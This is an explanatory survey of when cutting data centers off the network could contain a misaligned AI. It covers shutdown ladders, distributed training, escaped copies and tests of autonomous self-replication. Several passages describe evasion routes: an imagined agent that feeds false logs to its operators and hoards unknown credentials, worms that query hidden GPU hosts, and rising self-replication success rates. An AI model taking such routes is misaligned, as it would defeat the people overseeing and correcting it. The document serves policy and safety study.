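# When cutting data centers off the network would and would not contain a misaligned AI

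## Where a frontier model runs and what it means to contain one

Network isolation is an emergency measure that cuts a data center's data links to the outside while the machines inside stay on. Researchers discuss it as one response to a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The press calls this and similar measures "kill switches". They drew much attention in 2026, when members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products.

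How hard an emergency stop would be depends heavily on its scale. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Scientific American, September 2026), Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research institute RAND, on the local version: "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer told Hall that doing it worldwide would be almost impossible. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), really strong AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. Which description fits a given emergency depends on where the AI runs and what people want the cut to achieve.

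### The parts of a running system

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It is a neural network, a very large set of simple connected units, stored as a file that records the strength of each connection as a number called a weight. Anyone who has the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model.

Training produces those numbers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The chips must work as one computer. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that each chip processes a slice of the training data and shares its result with the others before they all update the model together, so one slow connection leaves the rest idle. Developers therefore pack the chips close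 together and connect them with a very fast network, forming a cluster.

Once a model is trained, engineers copy its weights onto other machines, which answer requests from users. This is called serving, or inference. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper on the shutdown powers of US authorities, notes that serving takes far less computing power than training, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, less visible and more numerous than the sites that could have produced it. An operator with the weights, the supporting software and suitable hardware can also start another instance without new training, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, although every instance needs energy, memory and maintenance.

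A model by itself only turns input into output. An agent is a model with software that connects it to tools, such as a web browser or a stored memory, and feeds the results back to it. By repeatedly assessing the situation, acting and observing what happened, an agent can carry out a long task with little human help. The model proposes each action, and the software executes it within the system's permissions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore treats the model, controlling software, memory, tools, credentials and environment as a single system to assess.

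Much of that configuration can be outside the data center. The controlling software may run on a customer's server in another country. Credentials (passwords and access tokens) give access to accounts at cloud companies, email providers, or banks, and those accounts remain whatever happens to the data center.

### Where the machines stand

The largest sites are easy to spot. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware as of November 2026. Colossus 2 follows with about 946 megawatts, then OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The capacity figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and about four in five should fall within a factor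 of 1.4 of the true value. The ranking mostly leaves out sites that will stay below roughly 100 megawatts, which Epoch AI finds harder to spot and warns can together add up to a lot of power.

In practice, giant data centers use the same chips to train models and to serve them to users. Project Rainier, the Amazon cluster behind Anthropic's Claude models, spans Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi, according to *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025). Most of its chips serve users, but some switch to training in the evening and return to serving when demand rises during the day. Microsoft has linked a site in Atlanta with one in Wisconsin so that both can work on a single training job, and it designed these sites to serve models to customers as well.

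One company's model may also run on other companies' premises. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on three families of chips and sells access to it through the three largest cloud platforms, Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's (Anthropic 2026). An agreement with Amazon adds serving capacity for Anthropic in Asia and Europe. A single data center can also run many jobs at once, or have several users who share only the building. Cutting off a building therefore cuts off a model only if the model runs nowhere else, and it can also cut off unrelated work.

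The possibilities range from a concentrated case to a spread case. In the concentrated case, all the computing behind the dangerous activity happens at a few known sites. In the spread case, independent copies run at many sites or in many rented accounts, some of which defenders don't know about.

### The links that join a data center to the world

Without a network, "a data center is an island" (DrPeering, *The Networked Data Center Model*). Telecommunications companies, or carriers, bring in the fiber-optic cables and circuits that move data in and out. The carriers connect the data center to the internet, which Bryan (2024) describes in *What Are Data Centers?* as a network of networks. Thousands of mostly private companies operate those networks, and most of the traffic between them travels over fiber.

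Large technology companies also run private networks of their own. Meta (2025) describes three, and they do different jobs:

- The Classic Backbone runs from Meta's data centers to "points of presence", the places where its network meets those of outside carriers. Traffic to and from the public passes this way.
- The Express Backbone connects the data centers to one another.
- The AI Backbone, the newest, extends a single AI cluster over several sites, because the clusters Meta wants no longer fit on one campus. One pair of sites on it needs twice the capacity of the global backbone that Meta had spent the previous ten years building.

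Another network connects the chips inside the building. In network isolation, the operators cut every data link that leaves the site, but the machines keep their electricity and their connections to each other. Partial isolation blocks most links but leaves some services or routes open, for example so that staff elsewhere can still monitor the machines.

The definition is harder to apply when sites work together. If Atlanta and Wisconsin form one computer, somebody has to decide whether to cut off each site separately or the pair as a unit. Cutting off the pair leaves a much larger computer intact, and it depends on the long-distance fiber between the sites having no other connection to the outside. Cutting off each site breaks up the joint computer but also stops any legitimate job that runs across both.

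### What "stopping" an AI can mean

Loss of control is the emergency that would justify such a cut. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), defines it as "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Colgan and colleagues adopt this definition and exclude misuse by a human operator and ordinary system failure. In both excluded cases, the authorities can order an owner to act.

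Other definitions are stricter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term only to systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) similarly requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The RAND definition suits a discussion of isolation better. Disconnecting a site makes most sense early on, when oversight has failed but control is still fairly easy to regain, and a strict definition would exclude much of that period.

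The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drawing on evidence from before December 2025, judged that AI systems still lacked the capabilities for such a scenario, though they were improving in relevant areas. By October 2026, Colgan and colleagues had reported that agents had acquired and used credentials, tokens and accounts unknown to their operators. This is well short of a catastrophe, but it matters for isolation because operators will not think to close accounts they don't know about.

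Suppose the alarm has been justified and people want the AI stopped. They could mean any of four results.

1. **It can no longer act outside.** The AI cannot send messages, move money, break into other computers or give instructions to people beyond the site.
2. **It can no longer copy itself.** The weights cannot travel to machines elsewhere. More instances may still start on the chips behind the cut.
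3. **It no longer computes.** No machine is running the model. The weights still sit in storage, and someone could load them again.
4. **It no longer exists anywhere.** Every copy of the weights is gone, including backups, stolen copies and copies on other companies' servers. For a model whose developer has released the weights for download this is out of reach, since nobody can recall them.

Network isolation is meant to achieve only the first two, and only for the machines it disconnects. It does not achieve the third, because the model keeps running with all of the site's computing power. It helps with the fourth only by keeping the number of places to search from growing. Achieving the first two at one site also does not achieve them for the AI as a whole, since a perfect cut in Indiana does nothing to restrict a copy in Ohio.

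Isolation is a containment measure. Containment means stopping an AI from acting or spreading further, whether or not it is still running. Gruetzemacher uses the word in much the same way and accepts that the AI may survive "in a contained state". Neutralization, which means removing the threat for good, is a separate, later task that must succeed before anyone can safely reconnect the site.

To contain an AI, on this account, responders go after the infrastructure that it needs in order to survive and operate. Gruetzemacher lists five "survival dependencies":

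- data centers
- networks
- autonomous robots
- production, meaning the industry that makes things
- the generation and distribution of electric power

The five are ordered roughly by how much harm shutting each one down would do to everyone else, starting with the least. An AI would need all five to function at global scale, but only some of them to survive at local or regional scale. This matters for isolation because a data center with electricity and working chips can keep a model running without a network. Cutting the network limits what the AI can reach, but stopping the computation would require another measure.

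Gruetzemacher also sorts the measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 measures stay within a single facility. Class 1 includes shutting down particular computing clusters or cloud regions and disrupting networks, selectively or broadly. Class 2 is the widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power, which could harm billions of people. Isolating one data center falls into Class 0, and isolating many falls into Class 1. Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to require isolating just two or three sites, because an incident that has spread beyond one building probably involves distributed copies or many agents acting together. If so, the concentrated case covers fewer incidents than it first appears to. Clusters like Rainier count somewhat against this guess, because a single owner's machines there are already spread across three states.

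### Where isolation sits among the emergency measures

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder with six rungs. Network disconnection appears on it twice.

| Rung | Measure | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection and canceling of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI holds accounts or credentials that no human knows about |
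| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operators | Many private parties have to act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
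| 6 | Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

A deployer is a firm that uses a developer's model. Transit providers carry other networks' traffic, internet exchanges are places where networks connect to each other, and colocation operators rent data center space to other companies for their machines.

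Rungs 2 and 5 both leave a site without outside links, but they differ in who decides. On rung 2, the people who run the system disconnect it themselves. Rung 5 is for cases where they will not or cannot, and the authorities have to work through the companies that own the cables and the building. This is also why forced disconnection comes later on the ladder than shutting down an entire facility, which is surely harsher on the machines but which the operator can do alone.

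An imagined case in the same white paper shows how the early rungs can fail. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model for private use, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a colocation data center. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospital systems and utilities, and feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's own monitoring detects nothing. The developer has no operational control over the adapted agent, so rung 3 is not available. The agent has also been creating new credentials under the firm's verified billing relationship, and no complete list of its access exists, so rung 2 fails too. Rung 2 pairs disconnection with canceling credentials because a copy or an accomplice elsewhere can still log in with a stolen password after the rented machines are unplugged.

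Each measure on the ladder can be applied narrowly or broadly. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts interventions by level, from the hardware and physical infrastructure up to the software and communications that let an AI act. At every level it identifies an "intervention owner", the party with technical control over the switch. On the network, for example, an owner can block one internet address for a while or sever the connections between a great many. In the physical infrastructure, an owner can disconnect one chip or a whole data center. The broader the action, the more it disrupts people who have nothing to do with the incident.

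Cutting every link to a site thus affects all of its other customers but only a small part of the internet. Whether that scope is right depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues think that blocking an address or withdrawing access could be enough to stop a malicious person from misusing a commercial model. If an agent has escaped without its deployer noticing, responders may need several broader measures at once, and much more coordination among the organizations that control them. Whoever gives the order needs to know where the incident originates, the least disruptive way to halt it, who controls that measure, and how to check afterward that it worked.

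The first of these may be the hardest to find out. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down AI systems is technically fairly straightforward when they are confined to data centers, but tracking down the hardware that a rogue system runs on could be very difficult or "effectively impossible".

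## The argument for isolation when the danger sits in a few clusters

When an AI runs only in data centers that its operators can list, the case for cutting the network is simple. The AI acts on the world through the cables, so cutting the cables stops it from acting, and people then have time to work out what went wrong. This reasoning needs five premises:

1. All the computing behind the dangerous activity happens at known sites.
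2. The AI needs links to the outside to do serious harm.
3. Responders can cut every one of those links.
4. They do so before a copy of the AI leaves.
5. Whatever goes on inside the sites does no unacceptable harm until somebody deals with it.

The argument fails if any of the five is false, but the consequences differ.

| What turns out to be the case | What the cut then achieves |
|---|---|
| The AI also runs at sites nobody has identified | It stops the known part, and the rest carries on |
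| The harm does not depend on the network | The harm continues, and the site's other users lose their service for nothing |
| One link stays open | The AI has less capacity to act, but a slow line may be enough to send instructions or passwords |
| A copy left earlier | Responders hold one copy and have to search for the others |
| The activity inside is harmful in itself | Responders gain time, but so does the AI |

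The practical questions are whether people can cut every link, do it quickly enough and safely leave the machines running. The premises about known sites and outside links are more basic, because without them there would be little reason to cut the network.

### A cut at one large site

Microsoft's Atlanta site both trains and serves models, for Microsoft and for OpenAI. Suppose a misaligned model is running at a site like this, and staff disconnect all the fiber leaving the site.

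Cutting off the data centers stops users' requests from reaching them. A user in mid-conversation gets an error message, tries again, and probably reaches another site. Microsoft designed these data centers to share training and serving work with the rest of its worldwide fleet, so the second attempt may well reach the same model. If the fault is in the weights, the operator has to withdraw the model everywhere else too.

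Cutting a site off the network separates agents acting outside it from the model that makes their decisions. The controlling software on a customer's server sends its latest observations to the site and gets no answer, so the agent stalls unless the customer has set it up to fall back on another site or another company's model. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stopping the source at this stage can prevent further damage but leaves the earlier consequences in place. Emails the agent has sent are still in people's inboxes, and a program it installed on somebody else's computer may keep running without the model.

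Isolating a data center does not stop a training run confined to the site, because the chips are still connected to each other. Any stage of training that calls on outside tools or services would stall, but a run that reads its data from local storage could go on for weeks. The resulting model might be more capable than the one that caused the alarm. Engineers elsewhere could no longer watch the run, because their monitoring uses the links that were cut. Anyone who isolates a training site therefore needs people inside who can stop the run by hand.

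Cutting off one site usually halts a run that spans several, because the chips have to wait for one another. If Atlanta drops out, the chips in Wisconsin finish their share and wait for data that never comes. For such a run, the cut does more than containment requires because it also stops the computation. But engineers or automatic software could restart the run at the remaining site from a saved copy of the model.

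### How much computing a few sites hold

The record for computing power at a single AI data center has doubled every seven months on average. Epoch AI measures this power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would together match a site's peak speed. The largest site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and about 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million in July 2026, and that no other site would be much larger until the second half of 2027.

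Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A government could therefore reach the owners of most AI chips by contacting five companies.

Finding the chips themselves is harder. In March 2026 the largest site had about 3 percent of all the AI computing power sold worldwide through 2025, and all the sites in Epoch AI's dataset together had about 26 percent. Epoch AI looked for the biggest sites first and doubts that it missed many bigger ones, so much of the remainder is probably in smaller data centers. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centers. That can be true only if "large" includes sites much smaller than the largest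 ones.

The public list is also a poor test of what responders would know. Amazon knows where its chips are, even if nobody has found the building on a satellite image. The share of a developer's computing at one site matters more for isolation. At the end of 2025 the world's largest AI data center was New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, with about 470,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic was using about 1.19 million in total, according to the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Cutting off New Carlisle would thus have removed roughly 40 percent of Anthropic's computing power. The share could have been anywhere from about a quarter to a little over half, given the uncertainty in Anthropic's total, so even a very concentrated developer has somewhere else to run its models.

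The computing does happen at "known sites", but because developers rent hardware, no single person knows all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic is the listed user of Colossus 1, which belongs to a competitor, SpaceX's AI division, and it shares Colossus 2 with that division and the coding company Cursor. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and then rents them out to its own customers. In such a case, the developer knows which model is misbehaving, but a company it has no contract with knows which building to cut off.

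Much of the world's operating AI computing power also lies outside the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of it at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. This outside capacity doesn't matter while the AI stays where its developer put it, but a copy that got out would have many places to run.

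### Training across several sites

Developers are already training single models in more than one building. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one data center building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips in several, according to *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026). Meta expects its next models to need millions of chips working in step, more than any single location can power, so it is extending its training across regions that may be more than 200 kilometers apart.

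Distance slows training only slightly if the connection is good. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters (roughly, weights) in two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Nvidia reports that the pair achieved over 96 percent of the efficiency of a single site.

The premise that responders know the sites mostly holds even when a cluster spans several campuses, though their list of addresses would be longer. Twenty giant buildings are about as visible as one, and the private fiber between them is expensive and leaves records. Epoch AI considers computing easy to track whether it sits in a few massive data centers or in a larger number of smaller ones that share dedicated fiber. In June 2026, Epoch AI still described clusters that span several campuses as uncommon and demonstrated only below the largest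 scale.

The training method matters more, because it determines what each site holds. In Meta's system, the buildings divide the weights among themselves and fetch missing pieces over the links as needed, so one isolated building would not have the whole current model in its chips' memory, though it might still have a saved copy on disk. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method needs far less communication, but it puts a complete model at every site. Each site trains its copy independently for many steps, then exchanges compressed updates with the others.

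A newer version removes most of the waiting. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which ordinary connections between data centers can provide. When the team deliberately broke hardware during test runs, the system kept training after whole groups of machines dropped out, and added them back when they returned. In a simulation with very frequent failures, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful training, compared with 27 percent for the conventional method.

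Douillard's team wanted protection against broken chips, but the same design would make cutting off only some sites less effective. If responders isolated one of four sites, the other three would keep training their copies, and the fourth could rejoin the run once reconnected. Responders would have to isolate all four from one another or stop the job at each. The experiment was small, though. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, more than thirty times as many as the model Douillard's team trained.

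Sites could also become too small to notice, which would be a more serious problem for the argument. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulates a wealthy developer that wants to escape regulation. The developer splits its chips into groups, or nodes, small enough to fall below a proposed registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and joins them over a consumer-grade internet connection of 100 megabits per second. Rahman calculates how much useful training results:

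useful computing = operations performed × η × χ

Here η is the share that remains after losses from slow communication, and χ is a further penalty because small nodes cannot hold a model of the best size for the job. The largest loss usually comes from averaging many copies that have diverged.

To match the training computing of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, the developer would need 101 nodes and about $91 million of hardware. For that run η is 0.26 and χ is 0.37, so the developer benefits from only about a tenth of the operations it pays for. A run five times as large takes 4,706 nodes and $3.8 billion. This scenario involves a rich company with years to prepare, and it is hard to see a misaligned AI renting rooms for 4,706 nodes unnoticed. Practice has also lagged behind the simulation. Epoch AI estimates that the largest models trained over the ordinary internet by 2025 used about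 a thousandth of the computing of the frontier models of the time.

A training run spread over a hundred small nodes depends on the network far more than a run inside one building. Cutting the lines would stop the nodes from sharing training updates, but someone would have to know which lines to cut.

### Keeping the chips in few places

Some of the strongest support for isolating a few clusters comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organization that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (July 2025), three MIRI researchers judge shutdown fairly simple inside data centers. Their optimistic scenario is a rogue system that has spread to only a few sites that are easy to find. They are unsure whether shutdown is possible at all in their pessimistic scenario, where many copies run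 on personal computers or on a network of hijacked machines.

Their judgment of "fairly simple" is about switching machines off, and it applies only in part to isolation. Isolation also requires responders to find the machines, but it leaves them running. It therefore further assumes that the AI needs outside links to do harm and that responders can safely wait to deal with the activity inside.

MIRI proposes making the chips easier to find by bringing them together beforehand. The 2025 paper proposes moving AI computing into a small number of secure, registered data centers with regular inspections, and rates this as feasible but in need of significant work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, turns the idea into a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit anyone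 from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Governments would locate existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips.

The treaty is meant to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, but it would also help considerably with emergency isolation. Officials would already have the data centers' addresses, and each site would have somebody present who doesn't work for the developer. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

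The plan also works better for training than for running a finished model. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, notes that a few chips can run a frontier model. The weights of the biggest openly available models take up about 1 terabyte, and sixteen H100 chips have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, so a cluster small enough to escape the treaty's monitoring could probably run one. Barnett concludes that containing a dangerous model after training may be prohibitively difficult, and that it would be far easier never to train it.

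Isolation may work better when the danger is concentrated in a few clusters, because a large population of busy agents is expensive to run, even if a single copy is not. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that even models anyone can download need specialized computing to be used at scale. That computing usually sits in centralized clusters and costs more than most people can afford, so access to the clusters gives authorities a definite place to intervene. Cutting off the large sites might leave a few copies running elsewhere, with much less capacity to act. Whether that is sufficient containment depends on how much damage a few copies can do.

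### Does the AI need the network?

Cutting data centers off the network would contain most of the harms people fear from a misaligned AI. However intelligent it is, the AI has to send data out of the building to break into a hospital's computers, transfer money, hire a laboratory or deceive a voter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is skeptical of simple off switches, but it supports this premise. It argues that superhuman performance on cognitive tasks does not by itself establish an existential danger, because the consequences depend on resources and on how the system's outputs reach the world. An isolated model would still have plenty of computing power, but almost no way to affect anything outside the data center.

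One exception to this premise is harm already under way. The same paper distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it takes part in. If people or other programs have already received the AI's instructions, they can finish the work without it. Cutting the connection in the first hour of an attack would therefore prevent much more harm than cutting it in the second week.

People can also carry a model's output out of an isolated site, which cutting cables does not prevent. The site may still have staff reading screens, and a model with no tools can have substantial influence if somebody acts on what it writes.

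The argument for isolation fits slow harm less well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a gradual route to disempowerment, in which people delegate more and more decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. This scenario involves no attack over the network, and at no point would it be obvious that somebody should disconnect a data center. Isolation was never meant for this kind of harm, but the scenario shows that the premise covers incidents and not every way AI could go wrong.

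Finally, a danger can grow inside an isolated data center. Barnett's definition of a "catastrophically dangerous" model includes one that only helps develop a more harmful successor. Given enough chips, a model capable of automating AI research could do much of that work while disconnected. The successor would still need a way out before it could hurt anyone beyond the site, so the premise holds, but the longer the machines stay on, the more harm an eventual mistake would do.

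When the danger sits in a few clusters, the premise holds well for harm that has not started yet and has to pass through a machine. One example is the imagined intrusion campaign against hospitals and utilities, if responders catch it early.

### What the "off switch" argument takes for granted

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) examines the common reply that people can always switch a dangerous computer off. The paper accepts that this often works, since operators can disconnect a model on known infrastructure, withdraw its permissions or shut down its hardware. But the reply holds only if people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components within their reach, and interrupt it without creating an even greater hazard.

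Two of these conditions are close to premises already on the list. Identifying the danger in time is part of acting before copies leave, and tracing it to accessible components is part of knowing the sites. The five premises leave out the condition about a greater hazard. A cut could contain the AI perfectly and still be a mistake because of what else it stopped. To justify giving the order, the argument therefore needs a sixth premise that the cut would do less harm than the AI.

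Dependence makes that condition hard to meet. OpenAI's products have around one billion users, according to Epoch AI, and some of them will have built the model into work that other people rely on. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay that grew out of a conversation with officials at the British foreign ministry, lists dependence among six properties that make a system hard to turn off, along with speed, harm that nobody notices, robustness, the ability to defend itself, and a tendency to spread. Unplugging a system that people depend on is less desirable because it damages other things of value, and the people those things belong to have a reason to resist. The essay also raises the question of who the "we" doing the unplugging would be.

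Its author expected the most immediate trouble to come from this kind of collateral damage, and thought emotional attachment to AI systems might matter as much as economic need. Barnett also lists society's dependence on AI among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain it, and classifies that dependence as difficult to reverse.

An escaped copy would defeat the argument for isolation because disconnecting the cluster would no longer contain the AI. Dependence on the cluster's services doesn't defeat it in that way, since officials can still cut the cables. They are more likely to hesitate, or to leave a few services connected for the sake of a hospital or a bank. Concentrating computing in fewer sites makes each one easier to find and disconnect, but it also makes this problem worse, because each site carries more services that would be lost.

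Preparation would reduce the disruption from cutting data centers off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems, staff who can still do the work themselves, and rehearsed procedures for switching over. Independence matters because cloud companies already keep spare capacity so that a service survives the loss of a data center. If that capacity runs the same model, switching to it would keep a hospital working but would also keep the misaligned AI running.

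## Why isolation fails once copies run at many sites

Isolation depends on knowing where the AI runs, and that is the premise most likely to fail when an AI spreads. Cutting off one site stops a model that runs only there, even if it acts through thousands of accounts and machines elsewhere. But once independent copies of the model run at many sites, responders have to find every copy.

### Acting widely and computing widely

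In the imagined attack on hospitals and utilities in Colgan and colleagues' white paper, the agent has broken into a few hundred organizations, but it runs on rented machines in a single colocation data center. The agent makes every decision about what to do next inside a hospital's network on those machines, so unplugging them would leave nothing directing the break-ins.

Suppose the agent had also installed a full copy of its model at fifty of those organizations. The list of victims would be the same, but disconnecting the data center would isolate only one of 51 copies. The other fifty would keep running because they don't need contact with the original. The length of the list is therefore poor evidence of how many sites would have to be disconnected.

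Responders can get better evidence of whether copies are running elsewhere by disconnecting the known site and watching whether the break-ins continue. If a hospital changes its passwords and the intruder still finds another way in, a model is probably still running somewhere. If the intruder never gets back in, the intrusion probably depended on the disconnected site.

Many incidents would fall in between. Before the cut, a model running at one site may have left simple programs on outside machines, where they would keep running without it. Such a program might copy a hospital's files every night or lock them on a set date, but it only follows its code, so it could not work out a new plan if the hospital changed its defenses. For responders this is ordinary malware, which can still be very hard to clean up. However, a program could also be written to do its damage if it stops receiving signals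 from the model, and the cut would then set it off.

The distinction gets harder to apply when the programs left outside can query a model. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, that does this. Infected machines with a graphics processor, or GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models), run their own copy of the model. Weaker machines, such as smart household devices, send their queries to one of the GPU machines, so the worm can act from many more machines than the few that run the model. Disconnecting a GPU machine disables the devices that depend on it, unless they can reach another. Responders should therefore start with the GPU machines, though disconnecting any single one won't stop the whole worm.

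| Left outside after the cut | What it can still do | What responders have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and stolen passwords | Nothing, until someone or something logs in | Cancel them |
| Simple programs | Repeat fixed instructions | Clean the machines, as with other malware |
| Programs that can query a model elsewhere | Adapt, as long as some model answers | Find and block the model they use |
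| A full copy of the model on suitable chips | Everything the original could do with that much computing | Find the site and cut it off too |

The AI remains active only in the last two rows. Anyone planning a network cut should still expect to deal with the first two, because an AI that has acted widely for weeks will have left plenty of both behind.

### Why so many places can run a copy

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and a small model may need only one. Air, Volkov and colleagues (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026) ran a 27-billion-parameter model on a single A100, an older Nvidia data center chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Renting chips for 200 copies would cost less than $10,000 a day. The same model also fits on a top consumer graphics card, so it could run on a home computer.

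Models also need less and less hardware to reach a given level of ability. When Air and colleagues tested whether models could copy themselves to another machine, a 27-billion-parameter model on one A100 did better than an earlier 122-billion-parameter model from the same family did on two H100s, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour. If this continues, the same budget will pay for more copies of equal ability.

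Anyone can also download strong models. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also had strong abilities of this kind. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of the paper's simulated tests. Anthropic, which published the paper, competes with Zhipu AI, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber capability.

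Open-weight models matter even if the misaligned AI is a closed model. A closed frontier model would have to copy its own weights out of the data center before it could run elsewhere, and the largest ones need specialized hardware. Air and colleagues point out that it could instead set up agents that run on a downloadable model and give them instructions. These agents would be less capable than the original and might not pursue its goals very faithfully, but they would keep working after the original was cut off.

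Copies could run even on household devices, but they would have little computing power. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), by Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman, considers devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. According to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese press report on their work, the two bought fifteen TV boxes for $55 each and divided a 26-billion-parameter model among them by hand. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, most of them cheap TV boxes and routers, had more than two million devices at its peak. Two million TV boxes could run about 133,000 copies at once, but their combined output would only match that of about 40 H100 chips.

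In May 2026 the largest single AI data center had about 19,000 times as much computing power as that, so the kind of spread that is hardest to shut down is also very weak. I would not call it harmless, since a slow copy can still hold on to stolen passwords and wait for a better machine. But if responders cut off the big sites and the AI remained only in two million living rooms, it would have lost nearly all of its computing power.

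### What the replication tests have found

An AI may not be able to get onto other machines by itself, even if many of them could run a copy. Researchers call the ability to do this autonomous replication and have tested it in increasingly complete forms.

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues' *RepliBench* (2025) split autonomous replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, getting model weights out, installing a model on new machines, and staying there for a long time. It tested five frontier models on 86 tasks in 20 groups. The models succeeded on many of the components but did not pose a credible threat of replicating on their own. Among other things, they struggled with the identity checks that some services require.

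The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked 11 of the 20 groups over time. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 percent. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves and staying in place. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where an AI has to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing. If four steps each succeed 60 percent of the time, all four succeed only about 13 percent of the time. An AI can try again, but each failed attempt gives people another chance to detect it.

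Air and colleagues, at the nonprofit Palisade Research, tested the steps as one continuous task. They told an agent to break into a particular server and set up a working copy of a model there. They counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests. The closed models copied the weights of an open model, Qwen3.5-122B, because outsiders don't have access to the closed models' weights.

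| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | | 33% |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested.

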